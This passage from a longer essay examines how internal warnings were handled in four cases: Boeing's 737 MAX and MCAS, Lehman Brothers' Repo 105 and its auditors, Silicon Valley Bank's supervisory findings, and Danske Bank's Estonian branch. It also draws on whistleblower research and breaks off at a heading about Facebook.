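On December 17, 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an e-mail, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" with MCAS, "or is there some checking that occurs?" He had identified the fault that began both fatal sequences, but he asked about it and did not write that a bad sensor could bring down the plane. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the two congressmen who led the inquiry, left out the second half of his question in a summary letter to colleagues, which makes him sound more certain that there was a problem.

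The date also matters because Boeing changed the design. As of December 2015, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the plane handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If an engineer had answered "we can live with a bad sensor" in December, that answer might have been right at the time but wrong after the March changes.

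In June 2016, Boeing engineers came closest to predicting the crashes. On June 13, a test pilot found that MCAS worked against his attempts to trim the plane (set the stabilizer so that he didn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls). The engineer who had asked about the sensor recommended that Boeing examine this through its formal process for reporting faults. Two days later, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle or speed reading was faulty. A colleague replied, "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately," but it did not do so in either crash.

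On June 20, someone else in the discussion wrote that he did not think the issue concerned safety, except that pilots "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim." That exception fairly describes what happened to the Lion Air crew. On June 22, participants in a meeting discussed a false high reading, concluded that other systems would also react to it, and recorded that there was "No need to redesign to address this." They also decided against additional flight tests.

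Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage repeated activations with well-known techniques. An earlier flight gave that judgment some support. The day before the Lion Air crash, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit of the same plane recognized the trouble and told the crew to switch off power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In a simulator session that an engineer described in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic."

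That finding appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would handle all the alarms that a failed sensor sets off at once.

The committee released the 2015 e-mail at a hearing in October 2019 and described the June 2016 exchanges in its final report, so outsiders read the engineers' questions only after both crashes.

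### The pilot who may not have been told

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after Boeing's leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS, he asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee found no evidence about whether anyone had told him about the stronger version by then.

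That November, Forkner told a colleague in instant messages that MCAS was running wild at low speed in a simulator, and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The messages caused an uproar when they became public in October 2019. They would have given a careful reader a reason to check what the FAA had been told about MCAS. But Forkner was not describing a faulty sensor, and he did not predict a crash. His request in March had reassured its recipient rather than raising concern.

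Federal prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former 737 MAX chief technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA about how much training pilots needed. They argued that simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million a plane (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*). On March 23, 2022, a jury in Fort Worth took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud (CBS News, *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). His defense was that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes, and the jury apparently accepted it (AVweb, *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*).

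The verdict shows that prosecutors did not prove fraud, but it does not establish who told Forkner what. If his defense was accurate, Boeing had a worse problem than one dishonest employee, because the person explaining MCAS to the regulator's training experts did not know about a change in what it could do and so could not have warned them.

### Ed Pierson and the factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On June 9, 2018, he wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. He reported that 38 unfinished airplanes stood outside the factory, the workforce was exhausted, and schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established processes. He feared they were building safety hazards into the planes. He wrote, "All my internal warning bells are going off," and recommended a temporary halt to production.

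Pierson's e-mail was an unusually clear internal warning. Campbell replied early the next morning that quality came before schedule and that Boeing was trying to give people time off. Pierson got a meeting only after more than five weeks and another e-mail. By his account, when he said at the meeting that the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Pierson retired that August. Boeing kept increasing production from 47 planes a month toward 52, and its chief executive later confirmed that it had not changed the rate in response to Pierson's concerns.

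Both planes that crashed probably left the factory soon after Pierson warned about mistakes in assembly. But investigators found that the crashes came chiefly from a design that let one false reading trigger MCAS repeatedly, which he had not predicted. He had not worked on that design and did not know it relied on one sensor.

The sensor that failed on Lion Air's plane came from a workshop in Florida that had rebuilt it, not from the Renton factory. A mechanic in Indonesia had installed it the day before the crash. A factory fault might explain why the plane had needed repairs, but not why the replacement sensor gave a bad reading. The House committee, which clearly admired Pierson, wrote that there was no evidence that the production issues he identified contributed to either crash.

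Pierson may have been right about a danger that did not cause the crashes. Rushed, tired workers do make mistakes, and Boeing's chief executive eventually said Pierson had raised some good concerns. His warning should therefore count as evidence about conditions in the factory. Citing it as proof that Boeing ignored a prediction of the crashes relies on hindsight bias and the fact that he named the right airplane.

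After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and spoke with a company lawyer. On February 19, 2019, he wrote to the whole board but got no reply before the second crash less than three weeks later. He eventually contacted the House committee, which had set up a hotline for whistleblowers, and testified in public that December. The U.S. House of Representatives printed his e-mails in the hearing record.

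### The four choices open to a recipient

Someone who receives an uncertain warning has four choices: make changes before the uncertainty is settled, look for more evidence, do both, or do neither.

| | Look for more evidence | Stop looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Change something now** | Act provisionally while studying | Act now |
| **Change nothing yet** | Study only | Accept the risk in writing |

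A recipient who thinks the warning is mistaken also belongs in the bottom right corner, because he could be wrong. If he writes nothing down, he has left the warning unanswered.

**Acting now** makes sense when the harm could be severe, the remedy is known, and further investigation is unlikely to show that the remedy is a mistake. By June 2016, MCAS nearly met these conditions. Boeing's tanker already had a version that used more than one sensor, and after the crashes Boeing changed the MAX to compare two sensors and to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly. Permanent changes carry risks, because new software can contain new faults, and engineers can't finish a plane if they redesign it after every question. But general engineering principles already favored a backup wherever one broken part could cause a disaster.

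**Acting provisionally while studying** makes sense when the possible harm is severe, nobody can determine its probability soon, and a partial measure costs little compared with the final one. TEPCO was in this position in 2008 and could have protected the backup power while the civil engineers argued about the trench. At Boeing, a short pause to inspect the unfinished planes would have given the company a better idea of whether Pierson's warning was right. Schedule pressure, which OpenAI staff later complained of too, makes a pause look more expensive than it may be, because managers can see the late deliveries but not the defects.

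A provisional measure has to work even if the warning is correct. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings that could push the nose down, but neither Boeing nor the FAA then told pilots that MCAS existed. The bulletin relied on crews to recognize the problem and respond in time. The first crash had already put that assumption in doubt, and the crew in the second crash also lost control.

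**Study only** is right when the result could change the decision and will arrive soon, and the risk in the meantime is small. Boeing could have done this in June 2016, nine months before the FAA certified the MAX, when the plane carried no passengers. It could have tested the disputed assumption directly by giving unsuspecting pilots a false reading in a simulator, along with all the alarms it causes. TEPCO's study could have changed its decision but was not expected to end soon. Someone who receives a warning can guard against such a delay by setting a deadline for the study and writing down beforehand what they will do if the result is inconclusive.

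**Accepting the risk in writing** is appropriate when the remedy would cost far more than the harm it is likely to prevent, or would create a comparable danger. Companies have to do this constantly. According to an internal complaint at Boeing, engineers proposed a backup way to calculate airspeed for the 737 MAX, and managers rejected it because of its cost and effect on pilot training. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, said he had not known of the proposal, but that the company turned down some changes because of schedule or cost, or because the plane did not require them. Such a decision can be legitimate if the person who makes it has the authority to do so and knows what the risk is.

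Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS but later told the committee that he had not known at the time that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow reaction could be catastrophic. His signature was therefore not evidence that he had accepted those risks. The reasoning behind the June 2016 decision was in an e-mail about a meeting but, according to Boeing, not in the formal certification records. A proper written acceptance would have listed its assumptions, including that MCAS would shut down if a sensor failed, and someone could then have checked them.

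## Telling auditors and supervisors: Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Matthew Lee, a senior accountant at Lehman Brothers, got his warning to people outside the company, unlike the Boeing engineers, whose questions about the 737 MAX stayed inside Boeing until after both crashes. On June 12, 2008, Lee told Lehman's auditors, Ernst & Young, that the bank had taken $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter and brought them back days later. The next day the auditors met the directors who oversaw Lehman's accounts and did not mention Lee's warning. Lehman filed for bankruptcy three months later.

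### How Repo 105 worked

Investment banks raise much of their cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank hands securities to a lender in exchange for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and its debts rise by the amount of the cash. From about 2001, Lehman recorded some of its repos as sales. It called them Repo 105 because it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. Lehman argued that this unusually large margin allowed it to treat the bonds as sold. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), written for the bankruptcy court, covers the practice in more than 300 pages.

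Suppose a small bank has $1,800 of assets, $1,700 of debts and $100 of its own money. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 18. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over $210 of bonds for $200 in cash and records a sale. It also records its right to get the bonds back as an asset worth $10. It then uses the cash to pay off other debts.

| Step | Assets | Debts | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
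| Before the deal | $1,800 | $1,700 | 18 |
| Swaps $210 of bonds for $200 in cash | $1,800 | $1,700 | 18 |
| Pays off $200 of other debts and publishes its accounts | $1,600 | $1,500 | 16 |
| A week later, borrows $200 and buys the bonds back | $1,800 | $1,700 | 18 |

If the bank had recorded an ordinary repo, the second row would show $2,000 of assets and $1,900 of debts. Paying off $200 of debt would only have brought leverage back to 18.

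Lehman published a "net leverage" ratio, which left out certain assets, such as securities it held as collateral. Repo 105 and similar deals that used shares together lowered that ratio by nearly two points in each of Lehman's last three reported quarters.

| End of quarter | Assets removed | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
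| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

An audit paper from 2007 noted that a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually big enough to justify reopening Lehman's books.

From mid-2007, investors were pressing investment banks to cut their leverage. Lehman could have sold some of its real estate holdings, but only at a loss, and the low prices would have raised doubts about the value of the holdings it kept. Repo 105 used securities that were easier to trade, so Lehman could improve its leverage ratio without selling the real estate. These deals cost more than ordinary repos, and Valukas found few documents, if any, that gave a reason for them other than improving the published figures.

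Valukas objected to Lehman's lack of disclosure. Its published accounts described its repos as loans, so a careful reader would have concluded that it had none that it treated as sales. He did not decide whether the accounting broke the rules. Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law and passed American securities through its London company.

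Many people in Lehman's finance department knew about Repo 105. Martin Kelly, the global financial controller, told two successive chief financial officers that the deals lacked substance and could hurt the bank's reputation if they became known. In April 2008 Bart McDade, a senior executive, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an e-mail. He had recommended a cap the week before, and authorized a reduction after he became president in June. Lehman's directors, its regulators and the credit rating agencies told Valukas they had not known about Repo 105.

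### What Lee wrote and what he said

Lee was the senior vice president responsible for accounting for Lehman's global balance sheet. On May 16, 2008, he sent senior managers a letter with six allegations. He wrote that the books showed about $5 billion more in net assets at the end of each month than managers had accounted for, and that tens of billions of dollars in balances had no proper support. He also alleged that Lehman valued hard-to-sell assets unrealistically, had spent too little on its financial systems, and relied on an office in India without enough knowledgeable managers. Finally, he said some senior internal auditors were not qualified for their jobs. The letter did not mention Repo 105.

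Lehman dismissed Lee within weeks. It was cutting jobs across the firm that year, so the timing alone does not prove retaliation.

Thomas Cruikshank, who chaired the board's audit committee, wanted a full investigation of every allegation, including any that Lee added later. Lehman's internal audit department led the work with help from Ernst & Young. Because the department was investigating a complaint about its own senior staff, the outside auditors' role was more important.

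William Schlich, the Ernst & Young partner in charge of the Lehman audit, told colleagues on June 5 that the letter was "on its face pretty ugly." Schlich, who had not yet interviewed Lee, added that he was confident it should not lead to significant problems with the bank's financial reporting.

Schlich and another partner, Hillary Hansen, did so a week later. Lehman's lawyer left the room so they could talk privately. Hansen recalled that Lee "rattled off" a list of further concerns, and her notes record that Repo 105 had reduced assets by $50 billion. She had heard the term but did not know what it meant, and said Schlich explained it to her afterward. Schlich told Valukas that he did not remember Lee raising the subject, though he did not dispute her notes.

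The two auditors then asked Gerard Reilly, a Lehman executive, about it. According to Schlich, Reilly said he knew nothing of such a use of Repo 105, and Hansen came away believing the figure was not $50 billion. The auditors did not follow up. A Lehman report dated June 11, the day before the interview, put the total at $50.383 billion, so they could have settled the point by asking the finance department for that document.

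Ernst & Young met the audit committee on June 13 and July 8 but did not mention Repo 105 at either meeting. On July 10 it signed a review report on Lehman's second-quarter accounts without reservations. On July 22, with Ernst & Young present, the head of internal audit told the committee that the investigation into Lee's letter had found no material issues. She did not know about the Repo 105 allegation.

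Lee therefore made his most specific allegation aloud, in the middle of a list, to a listener who didn't know the term. It might have been harder to overlook if he had put it in writing to Cruikshank. But he had told two auditors who were collecting his allegations for Cruikshank's committee, and he could reasonably have expected them to pass it on.

### The case against Ernst & Young

Valukas concluded that Lehman's estate had "colorable" claims of malpractice against Ernst & Young, meaning there was enough evidence to put them before a court. One claim concerned the handling of Lee's allegation, and the others the annual accounts for 2007 and the first two quarterly reports of 2008.

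The auditors had known of Lehman's Repo 105 policy for years, but they had assessed only the theory behind its accounting, not how many of these deals Lehman was doing or when. In 2007 Lehman gave them a document that listed $29 billion of the deals at the end of February, and Schlich did not know whether anyone had asked for later figures. Under the professional standards that Valukas cites, an auditor reviewing quarterly accounts should ask about significant transactions in the last days of the quarter. An auditor who thinks the accounts need a material correction should tell management, then the audit committee, and consider resigning if neither responds properly.

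Schlich maintained that an audit did not require him to consider the volume or timing of the deals, though he eventually agreed that "volume is a factor" in questions about a balance sheet. Valukas set out other defenses the firm might use: many auditing standards give general guidance and leave room for judgment, some may apply only if the auditor actually believes a statement is wrong, and management, not the auditor, prepares the accounts.

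The firm also had a good argument about the damage, since Lehman had three months left by June 2008 and nobody can show that a better-informed audit committee would have saved the bank. The directors disagreed about whether the deals mattered. Sir Christopher Gent thought that the committee should have been told the volume of the deals and that this should have led to further investigation. Henry Kaufman did not consider $50 billion significant, even if it moved net leverage by about two points.

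Ernst & Young agreed to pay $99 million in 2013 to settle a lawsuit by Lehman investors, and paid $10 million in 2015 to settle one by New York's attorney general. Neither case went to trial, so the settlements do not show whether the firm was negligent. The defenses about judgment are plausible for the earlier accounts but much weaker for June 13, when the committee had asked for every allegation and the auditors had recorded one in their notes the day before.

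### Two agencies with part of the facts each

After Bear Stearns, a similar investment bank, nearly collapsed in March 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also placed teams inside Lehman. Valukas told Congress he had found no evidence that Lehman withheld anything an agency asked for. The SEC didn't know about Repo 105, and he saw no sign that it had asked the basic questions about off-balance-sheet deals that might have uncovered it.

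The SEC knew that Lehman was breaking its own risk limits. Lehman had assured the SEC in writing that its overall risk limit could not be exceeded "under any circumstances." In October 2007 the agency's staff learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent over that limit, which the bank had recently raised. They asked whether Lehman had reported the breach to the right people internally, but did not tell the bank to comply. Lehman ended the breach by raising the limit again.

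In June 2008, Lehman told investors that it had a reserve of about $45 billion in cash and easily sold assets for emergencies. The SEC knew that summer that the reserve included $2 billion that Lehman had placed with Citigroup and could not withdraw without disrupting its business. By August the New York Fed knew that it also included nearly all of a $5 billion pledge to JPMorgan. Neither agency told the other at the time, though together they could have worked out that at least $7 billion of the reserve was not really available. On September 10, Lehman announced a reserve of about $41 billion. Two days later, an internal document put the part it could readily turn into cash at $1.4 billion.

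The heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC had negotiated an agreement to share information, but their staffs did not fully follow it. Each agency also had a reason to leave the decision to someone else. The New York Fed saw itself as a lender and the SEC as the regulator, while Christopher Cox of the SEC eventually said the SEC had no authority over the parent company. Valukas thought the SEC clearly had the authority but might have lacked the Fed's banking skills.

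He acknowledged that even a determined regulator might not have saved Lehman. But earlier action could have limited how much more risk the firm took, and investors would have had better figures when they traded its shares.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings

The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had fewer excuses, because they had authority over the bank and had written down many of its weaknesses. The bank served young technology companies, whose deposits were mostly too large for federal insurance to cover in full. While interest rates were low, it put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 percent of its face value once new ones pay 4 percent. A bank can wait for its bonds to mature and repay their full face value, but only if its depositors don't withdraw their money first.

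A supervisory finding is a written demand that a bank correct a weakness. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, not counting four on consumer protection. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* puts the usual number at other banks at around 10.

The supervisors' warning was less clear than the total of 31 findings suggests. About half concerned computer systems, data and outside suppliers. Six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers asked for it. Only one dealt with interest-rate risk, and the Fed put it in the less urgent of its two categories. The three findings of May 2022 on the board, risk management and internal audit were more urgent and addressed the reasons the bank had not dealt with its other problems.

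| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moves into the Fed's group for firms with over $100 billion in assets |
| November 2, 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity |
| May 31, 2022 | They issue urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 17, 2022 | They formally lower the bank's ratings and plan an enforcement agreement |
| November 15, 2022 | They issue a finding on its interest-rate model |
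| December 1, 2022 | A memo to senior Fed staff names liquidity as its greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 8, 2023 | The bank announces a loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise capital |
| March 9, 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion |
| March 10, 2023 | Regulators close the bank |

The bank's managers responded poorly to the danger. For most of 2022 the bank had no chief risk officer. When its model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits at the bank for longer. Long-lasting deposits are a better match for long-term bonds, so the model now showed less risk, although the bank held the same bonds. Lehman had done something similar by raising its risk limits. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had also removed its hedges, contracts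 that would have offset some of its losses as rates rose. The board would have struggled to object, because management had not given all the directors adequate information about risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*.

The supervisors were slow too. In the autumn of 2021 they considered rating the company's governance as deficient, but decided they didn't yet have enough support, partly because an earlier team had rated it satisfactory a few months before. They postponed the ratings until they had examined its governance, which took until the following summer. The enforcement agreement then needed comments from several offices, and the supervisors also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. Nearly seven months after the downgrade, the agreement was still a draft. As with TEPCO's tsunami study, they kept waiting for more evidence and had set no date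 for acting without it.

The Federal Reserve's review gives several reasons for this caution. Staff had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing one. The Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. Fed staff in Washington, who checked the supervisors' work, did not raise an alarm and rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

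These explanations come from an agency judging itself, and they rely partly on interviews with staff who had reason to blame pressure from above. No written policy had required them to demand more proof, and the effect on this bank is difficult to judge, according to the review. But in 2021 staff did drop an earlier agreement on the bank's technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, accepted in his covering letter to the review (Federal Reserve, 2023) that supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough.

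Since then the Fed has moved further toward lighter supervision. In November 2025, under Barr's successor, it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. That instruction could have helped at Silicon Valley Bank if examiners had spent less time on computer access and more on deposits. It could also have discouraged them from issuing the May 2022 findings, which were largely about procedures.

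The same month, the Fed changed its rating rules so that a large company could have one deficient rating out of three and still count as "well managed." It also dropped the presumption that one such rating would lead to enforcement action. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had only one deficient rating in August 2022, so under the new rules it would have counted as well managed seven months before it failed. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

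### Why the findings were secret

Depositors could not read any of these findings while the bank was open. American regulators treat findings, ratings and the letters about them as confidential supervisory information, and a bank may not publish them without permission. The Fed released the letters sent to Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed. In one of them, quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*, supervisors wrote that the bank's directors had "not held senior management accountable for executing a sound risk management program."

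The main argument for secrecy is the danger of a run. A bank ties up most of its deposits in loans and bonds, so even a healthy one can fail if enough customers demand their money on the same day. Customers who think others might withdraw also have a reason to withdraw first. If depositors had read in 2022 that Silicon Valley Bank had some 30 open findings, they probably would not have checked how many concerned minor matters such as computer passwords. Even the bank's own announcement of a loss on March 8, 2023, which included a plan to repair its finances, set off a fatal run.

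Secrecy also encourages candor. Bankers can show examiners an unfinished analysis or admit a weakness without making it public, and examiners can write bluntly even when they are unsure. If every finding became public, a supervisor might issue fewer of them or phrase them so mildly that the bank missed the point. GM's advice to its engineers on wording shows how people soften documents they expect outsiders to read.

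However, uninsured depositors and shareholders could lose money because of weaknesses they were not allowed to know about. The bank's published accounts showed the market value of its bonds, and by the end of 2022 the unrealized losses were nearly as large as its capital. But outsiders did not know that examiners had found the bank's liquidity planning and interest-rate model inadequate.

Secrecy also protected the supervisors, because nobody outside could ask in December 2022 why the agreement planned in August was still a draft. Earlier disclosure might have caused a smaller run, or forced the bank to raise capital while investors were still willing to provide it. It might also have caused the bank to fail sooner, and a single case cannot show which was more likely.

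Regulators could avoid much of the risk by publishing later. American bank regulators already publish most formal enforcement orders but keep informal agreements private, such as the one planned for Silicon Valley Bank. They could also publish a yearly count of urgent findings that had passed their deadlines, without naming banks. After several years they could release the letters themselves, including those to banks that survived, so researchers would not have to rely on failed banks alone. These disclosures would tell depositors little about any one bank today, but they would show whether supervisors follow up on their own demands.

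None of these arguments justified keeping Lehman's reserve figures from another agency. Two supervisors can share a finding without starting a run. The argument about runs also applies only to financial firms, since a carmaker or an AI developer has no depositors who could ruin it in a day.

### What an outside recipient needs

Before someone takes a warning outside the company, it helps to know what the recipient can and must do. The recipient needs a duty that is hard to pass to someone else. The SEC and the New York Fed could each say the other was responsible. Ernst & Young had a clear request from the audit committee, but its partners treated Lee's remark as a question for one executive. A better rule would have required them to send the committee a written list of all Lee's allegations, including those they doubted.

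The recipient of a warning also needs access to the company's records and to the people who understand them. The $50 billion figure was in a Lehman report that the auditors could have requested. Access is of limited use if the recipient waits for the company to volunteer important information, as the SEC seems to have done with Repo 105. SEC staff would have known which question to ask if they had had Lee's account.

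An auditor or supervisor can act on a warning without having the power to close a bank. Ernst & Young could not order Lehman to change its accounts, but it could have refused to sign the review report on July 10, and Lehman would have had to explain why to its regulator and investors. The Fed could have restricted Silicon Valley Bank's growth or ordered it to hold more cash. Telling someone who can only pass the warning back to management achieves little more than complaining internally.

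Finally, the recipient needs a deadline, with a consequence that follows unless someone decides otherwise in writing. The auditors had a July 10 filing deadline, but it applied only to the accounts, so they could meet it without resolving Lee's allegation. When the Fed issued its six liquidity findings in November 2021, it could have required the bank to hold more cash if it did not correct them by a set date. Supervisors could still have granted an extension, but one of them would have had to sign it and give a reason.

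## Going public: who does it, when and at what cost

Matthew Lee told Lehman's auditors about Repo 105 in June 2008, but the public did not learn of his warning until the bankruptcy examiner's report came out in March 2010. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Although auditors see a company's books, they revealed only about one in ten of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves.

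### Who brings a fraud to light

The study began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so the list would have missed few large frauds. The bigger risk was including companies that had done nothing wrong. Dyck and colleagues kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They also removed a few companies that seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity, which left 216 cases. Because companies settle these suits before a verdict, none of the 216 is a proven fraud.

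For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find who first set the scandal in motion. Often it was not the person the press celebrated. They credited the exposure of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sherron Watkins, the executive famous for warning Enron's chairman, had written to him privately. They had 152 cases left after excluding frauds that companies disclosed themselves, usually during a change of management or a financial crisis.

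| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Counting larger frauds more heavily raises the media's share to 24 percent. Employees probably played a larger part than the table shows, because company insiders may have secretly tipped off some of those journalists.

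Auditors have less to gain from exposing a fraud than journalists do. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. The risk of losing a client may help explain why Ernst & Young's partners settled for asking one Lehman executive about Lee's figure. None of the 17 journalists who broke a fraud story had moved to a worse job a year later, compared with 12 percent of comparable colleagues. An insider who passes documents to a reporter may therefore be helping the reporter's career.

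### What happened to the employees

Employees revealed 27 of the frauds. Ten of them stayed anonymous. Of the 17 who were named, 14 said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or sharply changed their duties. (The paper's introduction puts the anonymous share at 45 percent rather than 37, but its other percentages fit 17 named people.) Many also had to change industries, and often towns. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again."

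Fourteen out of 17 is a grim result, but the group is very small. The figure may understate how much people usually suffer for going public, since those who expected to suffer most presumably kept quiet. But some of the 14 may have lost their jobs before going public. Five of the 17 cases involved a suit for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the employee had lost the job for giving an internal warning or was taking revenge for an unrelated firing.

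The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection against retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it led more of them to come forward, though their data covered only about two years under the law. Over the same period, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent, after a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud.

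### Paying people to talk

Money seems to have made more difference than legal protection. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The government pays for much of the country's healthcare, so healthcare workers can often use this law. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries.

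Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its access to rewards. Its staff may feel more responsible for the public, or may work closer to the executives who commit the fraud. Dyck and colleagues tested the first possibility by comparing healthcare with other regulated industries, and the second by adjusting for the number of layers of management. The difference in whistleblowing remained, so rewards are the most likely explanation, although the test relied on only about two dozen employees.

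Three of the employees shared $140 million, but such suits took five to ten years and could easily fail. Where no reward law applied, information was hard to sell. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit by betting against its shares until he realized this would be insider trading. A short seller gave him nothing, a newspaper refused to pay, and the government would not hire him as a consultant, but a lawyer for shareholders gave him a small contract.

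### How much never comes out

All 216 frauds eventually became public, so they cannot show how many others stayed hidden. The same three economists tried to estimate that number in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron, all of them had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to scrutinize the old accounts, and journalists and short sellers were looking too.

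Suppose there are 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies, and 30 in each group are committing fraud. Ordinary scrutiny catches 10 of the other companies. If intense scrutiny catches all 30 of the former Andersen clients, the share of frauds normally caught is 10 divided by 30, or one third. An economist who sees only the 10 can then divide by one third to recover the total of 30.

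The actual estimate was also about one third, with a range from 24 to 45 percent. Dyck and colleagues used it to calculate that roughly 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If the count includes every company that misstates its accounts in some way beyond clerical error, the same method suggests a figure of 41 percent.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest before 2001 than other auditors' clients. If 45 of them had been committing fraud, the division would give 10 out of 45, or 22 percent, and would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden. The paper cites earlier research that found no more corrected accounts among Andersen's clients than among similar companies, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The method also assumes that the new auditors caught every fraud. They surely missed some, so even less fraud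 normally comes out than the estimate suggests.

This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring what the public never learns, but it measures fraud rather than internal warnings. A fraud can stay hidden without any employee having objected to it, and many internal warnings, such as the one about the tsunami risk at Fukushima, concern dangers that don't involve a violation of securities law.

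### Danske Bank: four years from report to newspaper

Howard Wilkinson ran a trading unit at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. The branch had a large, profitable business with customers from outside Estonia, many of them British-registered companies whose real owners were in Russia or other former Soviet states. In 2013 Wilkinson looked up one of these companies in the British register. It had filed accounts saying it was dormant while it was moving large sums through his branch.

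On December 27, 2013, he wrote to senior managers in Copenhagen. In the subject line, he labeled the message a "Whistleblowing disclosure" and accused the branch of "knowingly dealing with criminals." He reported that the branch had kept the customer after learning of its false accounts, and that the bank itself might have committed a crime. He sent more reports over the next four months. The bank's internal auditors visited the branch early in 2014 and confirmed much of what he had written.

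This was an excellent warning by the standards of the earlier cases. Wilkinson had labeled his message as whistleblowing and named a customer, and anyone could check his main claim in a public register. The bank responded by winding down its business with foreign customers by about the end of 2015, but it did not fully investigate past payments at the time. Wilkinson left in 2014 under a confidentiality agreement.

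The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* began reporting on suspicious money at the branch in 2017, and early the next year journalists revealed that an insider had warned the bank in 2013. In September 2018 Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm Danske had hired, reported that about 15,000 customers had moved some €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015. That total included all their payments, and the investigators did not establish how much was criminal money. They had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those that looked riskiest, and considered most of them suspicious.

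Wilkinson had not known the total in 2013, so his reports are evidence that managers knew what kind of customers the branch had, but not that they knew how large the problem was. The law firm concluded that the chief executive, Thomas Borgen, had not breached his legal duties, but he resigned and accepted that the bank had failed in its responsibilities in Estonia. Estonian journalists named Wilkinson the same month. He testified to the Danish parliament that November, after the bank loosened his confidentiality agreement. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about its Estonian customers and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

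### Facebook: four months from exit to newspaper

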